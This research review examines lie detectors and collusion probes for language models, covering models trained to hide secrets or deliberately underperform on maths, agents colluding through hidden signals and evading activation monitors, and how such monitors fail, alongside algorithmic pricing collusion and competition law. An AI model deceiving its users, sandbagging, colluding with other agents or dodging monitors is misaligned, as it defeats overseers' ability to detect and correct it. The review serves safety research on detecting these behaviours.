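In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues published a deception probe that later researchers have often used for comparison. They gave a language model each factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, and trained the probe to tell the resulting activations apart. Because the statement was the same both times, only the instruction could make the activations differ. Goldowsky-Dill's team trained another version on short role-plays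 in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive somebody, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues describe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026).

The probe scores a reply by averaging its scores for each word or piece of a word. In one test, the model acts as a trading bot and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a chance to lie.

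Goldowsky-Dill and his co-authors reported recall of at least 96 percent at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The alarm threshold was supposed to be the average score that 1 percent of ordinary replies exceed, but the code calculated it from the scores of individual words pooled across all the replies. With the correct threshold, recall fell to 73.2 percent. If 20 percent of models were deceptive, the chance that a model that passed the test was deceptive would then be about 6 percent instead of 1 percent.

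The false-alarm rate has a weakness too, because it comes from replies to everyday requests. An honest summary of a fraud trial might set off the probe more often. Smith and colleagues warn that a probe tested only on models that write out their intention to deceive may just be recognising language about deception.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared detectors on two kinds of lies. For the first kind, they instructed models to answer trivia questions falsely. Across 31 models, detectors tended to work better on more capable ones.

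For the second kind, they trained 13 models to hide something. Some invented academic citations, some deliberately did badly at maths questions in English, and others assumed the user was a woman, or a man, but denied having any idea of the user's gender. Each model mentioned its secret in the reasoning it wrote before answering, but denied it in the answer.

A model might deny a secret without holding the belief behind it, so Cooney and colleagues tested whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, they asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", in which the verb's spelling depends on the speaker's gender. On such tasks, the models built on the newer of two base models used the trained gender 78 percent of the time. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of unfamiliar maths questions.

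The table shows the median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers that the detector labels honest, so guessing scores 0.5. The follow-up probe reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?". The unrelated-questions detector, an older method, asks 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the lie and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model prefers each answer.

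| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained secrets | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

If the false-alarm rate stayed at 1 percent, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that Goldowsky-Dill's probe caught only about 5 percent of the lies. A negative result would then reduce a 20 percent prior probability of a lie only to about 19 percent.

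The AUROC is less discouraging, because the probe still scored a lie above an honest answer about three times in four. This suggests that much of the problem was the threshold, which was chosen on ordinary conversations and did not suit these models. An examiner could choose a better threshold, but only with labelled examples of that kind of lie.

The detectors also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in a model's instructions instead of training it in, Goldowsky-Dill's probe and the unrelated questions still did little better than chance, so they apparently don't work on this kind of lie whether the model is instructed or trained to tell it. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, so the training probably caused its lower score when the secret was trained in.

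A separate language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but its task was easier because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret.

They distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "there is less than a 5 percent chance that this model believes it has a certain goal". They think the weak hope is plausible and the strong hope is far out of reach. To support such a claim, researchers would need to know how often the detector misses lies by models that are trying to evade it. But researchers can measure this only on models whose beliefs they have already verified, and those models may be easier to catch.

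### Probes that follow something other than the truth

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as a normal assistant. That definition is debatable, because an actor who delivers a false line isn't lying, but it does test whether a probe tracks the facts or the character's beliefs.

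Most of the probes did well when the true answers came from the normal assistant and the false ones from the characters. But a probe could succeed just by recognising the instructions to play a character. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the same character instructions, the AUROC of Goldowsky-Dill's first probe on the Llama 3.3 model fell from 0.86 to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. The AUROC of the version trained on role-plays fell from 0.94 to 0.82.

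Another test separated telling the truth from following instructions. The researchers asked the model a simple sum and told it to put the answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. Goldowsky-Dill's first probe scored the correct answer as more honest only 17 percent of the time. It had been trained on examples in which honesty and instructions went together, and it seems to have been partly detecting whether the model followed instructions.

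Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on extra examples in which the instructions required a false answer. Its AUROC was perfect on the sums and on their two other tests for misleading cues, and 0.976 on the characters. That is a large improvement, but they had designed the training data with those cues in mind. On another model, Gemma 4, the follow-up probe from Cooney and colleagues was nearly perfect on the same three tests but scored only 0.17 on the characters. So a probe can pass every test for misleading cues that researchers have thought of and still rank most answers the wrong way round.

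A probe for punishment could fail in the same way. If punishments in its training data usually happened when prices were low, the probe might learn to detect low prices instead, and then miss an agent that punishes by dropping from a very high price to a moderately high one.

### Why deception is hard to label

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet tell how well these detectors work on strategic deception, the kind that matters most. In strategic deception, a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To measure a detector's recall, researchers need examples they can confidently call strategic deception, and to measure false alarms they need examples they can confidently call honest.

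Whether a false signal counts as deception depends on what the system believes and wants, because a false signal can also be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner thinks. A poker player who bluffs acts on a guess about an opponent's beliefs, and would act differently if that guess changed. A language model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog.

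Smith and colleagues then argue that researchers often can't establish what a language model believes. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with stage directions about its rigid posture and unblinking eyes, as though it were writing fiction. The trading-bot test has a similar problem, because its instructions give the model an elaborate character to play. Instructions can also change a model's beliefs. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to that identity so firmly that it may have believed its false statements.

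A language model's goals are just as uncertain. People who study animals can usually assume that an animal wants to eat or escape, and work out its beliefs from what it does. Nobody knows which goals to assume for a language model, and in an ordinary conversation it only talks, so there are no other actions to check its words against.

If these premises are right, a detector may score high only because it recognises role-play, or low because the test cases were not deceptive. This matters most for negative results, because nobody can measure a detector's recall without labelled cases.

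Smith and colleagues considered five ways round the problem:

- Researchers could look for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its motive. Such statements are easier to produce, but researchers still have to know what the model believes.
- They could take labels from the model's written reasoning. This works for many current models, but it tells them nothing about a detector's performance on a model that deceives without writing its plan down.
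- They could train a belief into a model and then train it to lie about that belief. They would still have to check that the model had adopted it.
- They could study deception in realistic tasks, where a model's actions reveal more about its beliefs. Real tasks also allow more innocent explanations.
- They could hope that detectors trained on simple lies also work on strategic ones. That may turn out to be true, but testing it requires the examples that are missing.

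The 13 models that Cooney and colleagues trained combine several of these ideas and partly answer the objection. The French translations are good evidence that some of the models hold a belief they deny. But the models learned from transcripts of their own base model acting out the secret as instructed, which another model had lightly edited. A model that began to deceive during ordinary training might work differently inside.

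### Whether looking inside can give high confidence

Some people have hoped that interpretability will detect deception that behavioural tests can't. A capable deceiver could behave exactly like an honest model during tests, but its computation would presumably be harder to disguise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that better interpretability could greatly improve our ability to set bounds on the errors an AI system might make.

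Sceptics agree that behavioural tests are weak, but they doubt that internal ones are much stronger. Networks spread features across many neurons, and current tools recover those features imperfectly. Researchers have no independent record of what a network is doing, so they can't be sure how much of it they have understood. Networks also seem to contain many rare special cases and partly learned rules alongside some tidy structure. Even someone who had explained 99 percent of a network would not know whether the rest could contain deception. A very capable system might also learn to compute in ways that a particular tool can't read. On this view, interpretability may well reveal deception, but failing to find any is only weak evidence that there is none. It is still worth using alongside other checks, because it may catch what they miss.

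One proposal is to run only the part of a network that people understand. If they could explain 99.9 percent of what the network does, they could build a new system from that explanation and discard the rest, including anything hidden there. Researchers are nowhere near doing this for a large language model, and harmless-looking parts might still behave badly together. The idea is more practical for pricing agents. A firm could study its agent, write a short program that captures the useful part of its behaviour, and use that program instead. The program might earn a little less, but an examiner could read all of it.

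Defenders of interpretability also point out, correctly, that if an honest model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test, only internal evidence can distinguish them. That evidence may still not be good enough. Many sceptics would rather rely on a model's written reasoning because it is easier to read than activations, but written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

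Lindsey's update also says that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Examples include catching misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't show and tracing the causes of incidents. Google DeepMind's team, which includes Smith and Nanda, had announced a similar change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems. Both teams may well make AI systems safer this way, but it is far easier to build a tool that catches some misbehaviour than one that can certify there is none. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

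### How coordination differs from deception

A lie detector looks for a conflict between what a model believes and what it says, but agents can coordinate without any such conflict. A price of 1.78 is not a claim, so it can't be false, and two agents can punish each other for undercutting without making a statement. An agent that uses language might lie if an examiner asked about its pricing strategy, and a lie detector could then help. But an agent that had learned to punish without recognising it as punishment could sincerely deny having such a strategy.

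An agent doesn't need a concept of collusion to coordinate either. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another piece's line of attack. A program that chooses moves by searching ahead can do this without any internal representation of a discovered attack. Smith and colleagues warn that deception, likewise, might have no common internal cause for a detector to find. The example fits pricing agents even better, because the agents in the 2020 market stored only estimates of profit, yet most of them made a one-round undercut unprofitable. A probe for the concept of collusion could therefore miss an agent that coordinates and flag a language model that is summarising a competition case.

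Coordination also depends on more than one agent. Researchers can look for deception in a single model, but whether an agent's rule keeps prices high depends on its rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this when they paired their frozen agents with unfamiliar rivals. An examiner who labels each agent separately would have to give a network the same label in every market, even if it coordinates in only one.

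In these respects coordination is harder to detect than deception, but in a simulated market it is much easier to label, because the examiner knows the demand formula and can calculate what a price cut would earn. Suppose two agents in the 2020 market both charge 1.78. If one cuts its price to 1.61 for a round, the other drops to 1.54 for the next round, and then both return to 1.78. The agent that cut its price earns an extra 0.032 at first. In the next round it can earn at most about 0.252, even with its best reply to 1.54, compared with 0.323 at the old prices. With a discount factor of 0.95, that is a loss of 0.068, so the cut is unprofitable overall, though it would have been profitable if the rival had stayed at 1.78.

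The examiner can therefore label the rival's response as an effective punishment of that cut without knowing what either agent believes. The label also doesn't depend on the network's activations, so it can serve as an independent check on a probe that reads them. This avoids the circularity Cooney and colleagues describe, in which researchers need one way of detecting lies to test another.

If the only question is whether a one-round price cut loses money, an examiner can use Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results to sort the pairs in the 2020 market. Frick's neural-network agents would be more useful for testing a probe. Learned punishments made such a cut unprofitable in about a third of cases, so there would be plenty of examples where it loses money and plenty where it doesn't. Because the agents learned their own rules, these examples would not be artificial in the way planted secrets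 are, and researchers could train as many more agents as they needed.

Cooney and colleagues worry that a capable language model could recognise an evaluation and tell easily caught lies during it, saving subtler ones for later. This is less of a concern for a simple pricing agent that receives only recent prices, because it has little information that could reveal a test. An unusual sequence of forced prices might still affect its behaviour. A language model that sets prices could also read the examiner's instructions, and might suspect a test.

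The calculation works less well for signalling, because a signal by itself may have almost no effect on profit. The calculation also requires accurate figures for demand and costs, which an examiner has in a simulation but may not have in a real market. An examiner who underestimated the firms' costs could mistake ordinary competition for punishment.

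## Probes for collusion among language model agents

Unlike a table or a small network, a pricing agent built on a language model can write out its reasoning before it sets a price, which gives an examiner text to read. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put such agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues built in 2020. Each run had 300 rounds. In every round, each agent (OpenAI's GPT-4) received its costs, both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and the plans it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention retaliation or price wars, or that the rival was also a program.

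The agents charged more than the Nash price, and a few words in the instructions affected how much more. One version told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profit, while another reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. In 21 runs of each, the first version led to clearly higher prices, with total profits close to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues also found high prices with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The agents had no training in this market, so their pricing came from the model's earlier training and its reasoning during the run. Asking the model about its intentions did not help, because GPT-4 replied that it would not lead a seller into collusion.

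### Price wars in the agents' plans

Fish and colleagues split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to sample sentences about avoiding a price war than to samples about starting one. The agents wrote about 25,200 plans, so fewer than 1 percent mentioned a price war, and an examiner who read 50 randomly chosen plans would probably have seen no mention of one.

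To test whether these remarks affected prices, the researchers rewound runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. On average the price rose by 0.039, or about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. When they inserted sentences about undercutting in the same way, the price fell by 0.038. Both tests erased the notes, so the opposite price changes show that the content of the plans mattered. The method resembles activation patching but replaces text instead of activations.

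An agent that fears a price war may not retaliate itself. Fish and colleagues looked for retaliation by running a regression on the prices from rounds 101 to 300. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, an agent changed its price by about 0.01 for every 0.10 change in its rival's price in the previous round. They regard this as consistent with a reward-punishment scheme. But by the market's demand formula, a firm that maximised its profit in each round would also move its price in the same direction as its rival's, by about 0.04. The agents' prices were sticky, so part of each change carried over into later rounds, but even if the rival kept its new price, the total response would be only about 0.02. The regression therefore can't distinguish punishment from competition. A better test would be to rewind a run and force one agent to undercut the other.

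### Whether the written reasoning matches the prices

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) asked whether a regulator could detect collusion by reading an agent's reasoning. They ran nine language models in markets with the same form of demand and compared what the agents wrote with what they did. In markets with three firms, for example, they recorded which rivals each agent mentioned, then tested statistically whether one firm's past prices helped predict another's.

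Agents that described these influences accurately were not noticeably less collusive. With three firms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned the highest profits, 36 percent of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level, although its reasoning matched the price data only moderately well. GPT-5's reasoning matched the data best among the eight models in that experiment, and its profits were 27 percent of the way to the monopoly level. Lee and Park report similar results for two firms, but their benchmark profits there (0.183 and 0.316) differ from the 0.223 and 0.337 that the demand formula gives, so the three-firm figures are safer to rely on.

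They also compared each model's reasoning with its prices. They used keywords to label each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral, and gave the price the same labels according to whether it was below, above or close to the rival's last price. On a scale where 0 means that each label was equally common in the reasoning and the prices, and 1 means that the two had no labels in common, the gap was 0.03 and 0.10 for the two Claude models, 0.23 for GPT-5 and up to 0.46 for the others.

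Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could have identified the Claude models' coordination from their reasoning alone, which fits poorly with the subtitle's claim that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion". Lee and Park never ran a monitor, so they have no recall or false-alarm rate for one. Their results show that accurate reasoning doesn't indicate competitive pricing, but a monitor could still catch an agent that accurately describes its own cooperation. The measure of intentions is also crude, because two agents that both charged the monopoly price in every round would count as neutral.

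Mistral 7B may be the most relevant case for showing that an agent has no coordination strategy. This small model priced slightly above the Nash level without using any cooperative language. It may not have been coordinating, but if it was, a search of its reasoning for cooperative language would have missed it.

### Combining scores from several agents

Researchers can also use probes to monitor language models, and since collusion involves several agents, they can examine them together. Rose and colleagues built a set of tests called NARCBench. In its main task, four agents form a committee and choose between two options. In half the runs, two of the agents receive secret instructions to push the worse option and a private channel for planning. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish the activations of these colluders from those of honest agents. The probe gives each agent a score,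 s.

A monitor then has to turn four scores into one verdict about the group. With the scores in descending order, two of the five methods that Rose and colleagues tried are

highest score = s₁

split = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − (s₃ + s₄)/2.

The highest-score and split methods can rank groups differently. A group with scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0 gets 3 on the highest-score method and 1.5 on the split. A group with scores of 2, 2, 0 and 0 gets 2 on both. The group with one extreme agent therefore looks more suspicious on the highest-score method but less suspicious on the split. Another method measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, without using the probe.

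Statistical theory gives a best test for a monitor that knows exactly which agents might collude and how collusion would change their scores. The monitor calculates how much more probable the observed scores are if those agents are colluding than if nobody is, and raises an alarm when that ratio is high enough. No other test catches more collusion at the same false-alarm rate. But if the monitor doesn't know which agents might collude, it has to consider every group of two or more, and there are 11 such groups among four agents and 247 among eight. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every possible group, and they think there probably isn't one. The best test also depends on how often agents collude and how strong the signals are. A monitor should look at the highest score in any round if collusion is rare but gives strong signals, and add up the scores if it is constant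 but gives weak ones.

The experiments support this. In one task, a blackjack player counts cards and uses a code hidden in small talk to tell a partner when to bet heavily. In one game, a question meant "sit out" and an enthusiastic remark meant "bet big". For each of the four language models tested on this task, the best method had an AUROC (the chance that a colluding group scores above an honest one) of 0.99 or 1.00. All five methods did about that well for Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1, but for GPT-OSS-20B, comparing activations scored 0.99 and the split scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. On six other tasks, such as getting flawed code past reviewers, the split did better, scoring 0.88 with Qwen3-32B's agents while comparing activations scored 0.48. These differences matter because an examiner has to choose a method before knowing which will work.

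Monitors that read the table talk did worse unless they were given examples of the signals to look for. Given examples from the committee task, the probes' training task, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 11 of the 20 collusive games without a false alarm. It caught all 20 when given examples of hidden card-counting signals. But there were only 20 honest games, so a monitor that raised no false alarms in them could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 14 percent.

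On the six other tasks, the best method for Llama 3.1 detected only 38 percent of the collusion at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. At those rates, a pass would lower a 20 percent prior probability of collusion to about 14 percent.

### Agents that receive the instruction and refuse

Rose and colleagues discarded committee runs in which the instructed agents did not collude, which left 36 of 50. In the remaining data, every colluder had received a secret instruction and no honest agent had, so a probe could do well by detecting the instruction. As a check, the researchers trained another probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as expected. But this check couldn't have exposed the problem, because neither half had received the instruction.

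Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested whether probes can tell colluders from agents that refuse to collude. They reused the NARCBench committee scenarios and added agents that received the same instruction as the colluders, plus a note that they had decided not to go along with it. These agents refused in the private channel. A probe trained the way Rose and colleagues had trained theirs could not tell the two groups apart (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, another published detector, which detects activations that drift from normal. It flagged 88 percent of the colluders and 85 percent of the refusers.

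Mohsin and Rahman then trained their own probe with refusers among the honest examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly and caught 86 percent of collusion attempts before the vote, at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. However, a refuser's prompt contained an extra note, so the probe might have been detecting the note. To test this, they removed the instruction, the note and the private messages, then reran the model on the same public messages. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. On a code-review task and with two other models, it fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the instruction probably accounts for most of the signal but not all.

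The probe also flagged 59 percent of runs in which the instructed agents neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. The probe's recall fell from 87 to 71 percent when agents knew that a monitor was reading their activations, and to 55 percent when the colluders were told to evade the monitor. These figures come from a slightly different way of combining the scores. Resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of the lost recall.

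The timing of a test can also make a monitor look better than it is. A rule that checked whether anyone had chosen the colluders' target option reached an AUROC of 0.990, but it could only be used after the vote. Comparisons with text monitors can mislead too, because in 57 percent of attempts no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. A program given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5 percent of attempts, so much of the probe's advantage came from information that was not in the public discussion.

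### Probes trained on free choices

To look for the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the secret instruction and told them they could choose whether to follow it. By the broadest count, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on these choices can't tell the two groups apart by detecting the instruction, because every agent received it. The table compares this probe's AUROC with that of the probe trained on colluders and refusers.

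| Test | Trained with refusers | Trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choice: joined against refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Removing the instruction could lower any probe's score because it gives the probe unfamiliar inputs. The 0.73 is also evidence against this objection to the test, because the probe trained on free choices kept more of its signal after the same change.

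The probe is still a weak monitor. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the basic version caught 19 percent of collusion attempts. Adding more honest agents to the training data, including some that chose whether to coordinate for an honest purpose, raised the detection rate to 45 percent. Adding more examples of agents that joined the collusion did not help. The worst false alarms came from honest agents that had agreed to work together in private.

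With 45 percent recall, a 20 percent prior falls only to

0.20 × 0.55 / (0.20 × 0.55 + 0.80 × 0.99) ≈ 12 percent.

That is still too high for Kaur's decision rule to clear the group, since the threshold is about 9 percent if clearing a colluding group is ten times as harmful as blocking an innocent one. The probe's 45 percent recall was also measured on agents told to collude, in the kind of committee the probe was trained on.

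### Goals trained into the weights

A trained pricing agent's strategy is in its weights, so there is no instruction to detect. Mohsin and Rahman came closest to this case by training a collusive goal into a model. They took replies from agents that had colluded under instruction, removed the instruction from the context, and trained the model to produce those replies. As a control, they trained another copy on replies from agents that had also coordinated in a private channel, but for an honest purpose.

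The copy with the goal voted for the colluders' option in 96 percent of pilot cases, and the control never did. A probe trained only on instructed agents separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. It scored 0.991 even on messages written before any colluder had argued for that option in public, so it wasn't relying only on what the agents said openly.

However, at the threshold chosen for the earlier experiments, this probe flagged every run with the trained-in goal, along with 21 percent of the control runs and 28 percent of runs with the original model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14 percent of the runs with the goal.

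The probe with many false alarms is more useful for ruling out collusion. If the 100 runs it caught were independent, its recall would be at least 97 percent with 95 percent confidence, and a pass would lower a 20 percent prior probability of collusion to about 1 percent. An examiner would have to investigate a quarter of the innocent groups but could clear the rest with some confidence. But the runs came from only ten scenarios, so they weren't independent.

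The probe may also have detected a style of reply rather than a goal, as Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge, because the model learned from the replies of instructed colluders and the control copy learned from replies that sounded different. They have better evidence that the direction their probe found affects behaviour in instructed agents. When they erased it from colluders' activations, the success rate of collusion fell from 41 to 26 percent, while erasing a random direction had no such effect. But adding the direction to refusers did not make them collude.

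### Collusion that nobody instructed

Rose and colleagues tested their probes on agents without instructions to collude, in a setting designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang. Two agents check each other's work, but a software bug cuts the work short, so neither can verify it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent behaved collusively, for instance by approving work it couldn't check. The agents put the collusion into words in only 2 of those rounds, according to Claude Sonnet 5.

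The five methods had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73, and three were no better than chance. Even 0.73 is of little use for ruling collusion out. If the scores of collusive and honest rounds both followed bell curves of the same width, a method with that AUROC would catch about 7 percent of collusive rounds at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. If it raised no alarm, a 20 percent prior probability of collusion would fall only to 19 percent. In another test, where agents could share a forbidden solution on a message board, the split did best, at 0.74, although it had been no better than chance when agents checked each other's work. That result rests on only four agents that posted a solution.

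Low scores may be partly due to inaccurate labels. Rose and colleagues say they don't yet know whether the agents that approved each other's work were colluding or just judging badly. If many of those agents had made honest mistakes, even a perfect collusion probe would have scored poorly.

Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to conversations that Shi and colleagues had released and got an AUROC of 0.50. A simple word-counting program reached 0.89, because those agents discussed their collusion openly. How much the text reveals varies widely, even between experiments based on the same work, so an examiner can't assume that uninstructed collusion will be either obvious in the text or hidden.

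### What this implies for coordination learned from reward

A pricing agent that learns to coordinate because coordination earns more is never told to collude, and it may never face a choice about whether to do so. It may have learned only to respond to a low price with a lower one. Such an agent has no secret instruction for a probe to detect, and a probe trained on agents that agreed to a plan may rely on a signal that this agent lacks. The success on a model with goals trained into its weights is encouraging, but that model learned by imitating agents that had been instructed to collude, not by earning rewards.

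A better test would use language models that learned to set prices from profit alone. Researchers could label these agents as they would simpler ones, by forcing an undercut and checking whether the response made the undercut unprofitable. The rewinding method that Fish and colleagues used would make this check possible at any point in a run.

The controls that Mohsin and Rahman recommend also apply here. Researchers should give all the agents the same instructions, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting the prompt. They should read the activations before the forced undercut, because the price cut that follows would reveal the answer. They should also match the price histories, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising high prices, and measure the probe's recall on agents from new training runs.

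## What competition law asks, and who must prove it

Under most competition laws, a court in a price-fixing case asks whether the firms agreed on their prices. A high price is usually lawful if each firm chose it independently, even if each knew that the others would probably charge the same. A coordination strategy that an agent learned by itself is not an agreement. So if an examiner found a punishment rule inside an agent, many economists would call it collusion, but a court might not treat it as an offence.

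### Agreement in American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, and usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. They skip that step for price-fixing agreements between competitors, which are illegal in themselves. In every case, the plaintiff must prove an agreement, or what courts have called a "meeting of minds".

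Few plaintiffs have a document or a witness that proves an agreement between competitors. *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a federal appeals ruling from the Third Circuit on hotel pricing software, explains that they can instead combine evidence of parallel conduct with "plus factors". Parallel conduct, such as several firms raising their prices together, is not enough alone because each firm may have had its own reasons. Plus factors include a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as competitors assuring each other of what they will do.

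The first two factors carry less weight in a market with few sellers. Each seller knows that its rivals would notice a price cut and match it, so it may keep its price high without any agreement. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is lawful. It closely resembles a reward-punishment scheme, because the rivals' expected response makes the cut unprofitable.

Two Supreme Court cases limit what a plaintiff can do with ambiguous evidence. In Monsanto v. Spray-Rite (1984), a supplier had stopped dealing with a distributor that sold at a discount. In Matsushita v. Zenith (1986), American television makers accused Japanese rivals of conspiring to charge very low prices. Under both, a plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently. If the evidence fits independent action as well as it fits conspiracy, the case should not reach a jury.

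That test applies after both sides have gathered evidence. To reach that stage, a complaint only has to make an agreement plausible, according to the Third Circuit. At trial, a civil plaintiff must prove that an agreement was more likely than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court held in United States v. United States Gypsum (1978) that the prosecution must also prove intent. Neither standard requires the defendant to prove that its agent has no coordination strategy.

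### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Two federal appeals courts have reached opposite results on GuestRev, a program that recommends hotel room prices. Its supplier, Cendyn, has advertised that hotels accept its recommendations 90 percent of the time. In both cases, hotel guests sued and a trial court dismissed their complaint before anyone had examined the software.

The Ninth Circuit decided *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, a case about hotels on the Las Vegas Strip, in August 2025. On appeal, hotel guests dropped their earlier claim that the hotels had agreed with one another to follow the prices recommended by Cendyn's GuestRev software. They argued instead that Cendyn's separate licences with each hotel had together raised prices. The court disagreed, because a licence left each hotel free to set its own prices and with the same incentive to compete for guests. It compared Cendyn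 to a market research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for a late check-out, but they would still be competing.

The guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the Ninth Circuit said its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared such data. The court also left open whether a firm restrains trade by letting an outside company make binding pricing decisions for it. That question could matter for agents that set prices without human approval.

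In Cornish-Adebiyi, decided in July 2026, guests of Atlantic City casino hotels alleged both an agreement and shared data. They claimed that each hotel sent its current prices and occupancy to the software, knowing that its rivals did the same, and received recommendations based on everyone's data. They also alleged that between 2017 and 2019 occupancy fell by 8 percent while room revenue rose by about 22 percent. A former Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

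The Third Circuit found these allegations sufficient and revived the case. It gave particular weight to casino hotels' unusually strong incentive to fill their rooms, since guests also gamble. If occupancy was falling, at least some hotels should have cut prices. The court thought their failure to do so supported an inference of collusion and added that "we can think of no other explanation".

Research on pricing agents suggests another possible explanation. The agents that Calvano and colleagues trained in 2020 passed up price cuts that would have been profitable in the short run, without any agreement to do so. The defendants could argue that their software had learned something similar, but they would have to explain how, since people at the hotels could override its prices.

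The two rulings can be reconciled despite their different outcomes. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that a claim of agreement between competitors can survive only if the complaint alleges that they pooled confidential data through the software. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel’s Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that the Las Vegas ruling would exempt shared pricing software from antitrust scrutiny, even though experts agree that such software can raise prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Las Vegas case in April 2026.

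The trial court in the Atlantic City case wanted the guests to explain in more detail how the algorithm passed information between hotels. The Third Circuit replied that the guests could not do that without access to the software. With access, an examiner could change one hotel's confidential data and check whether the price recommended to another hotel changed. The test would also have to cover data that influenced the software during training. Even so, it would be much easier than searching for a coordination strategy, and courts have shown that they care whether one hotel's confidential data affects the price recommended to another.

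### Contact between firms in European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It also prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition, but stop short of an agreement. Firms may adapt intelligently to their rivals' current or expected conduct, but they may not influence that conduct or reveal their own plans through direct or indirect contact if the contact's aim or effect is to distort competition.

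If firms have exchanged information as part of a concerted practice and remain active in the market, EU courts presume that they used it in deciding how to act. The authority must still prove the infringement, but a firm may have to rebut this presumption by showing that the information did not affect its prices.

A Lithuanian case shows how a firm can do this. Eturas ran an online booking system for travel agencies. At 12:20 on 27 August 2009, its administrator sent a message through the system announcing that, from 2 p.m., the system would reduce any discount above 3 percent to 3 percent. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority found that 30 agencies had taken part in an anticompetitive practice. Some said they had never received or read the message.

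The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case in 2016, and EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the judgment. The presumption of innocence bars a court from inferring that an agency knew about the message just because Eturas sent it. If other evidence shows that the agency knew, a court may presume that it took part. The agency can rebut this presumption by showing that it publicly distanced itself from the practice, objected to the administrator or reported the practice to the authorities. It can also rebut it with other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving discounts above 3 percent.

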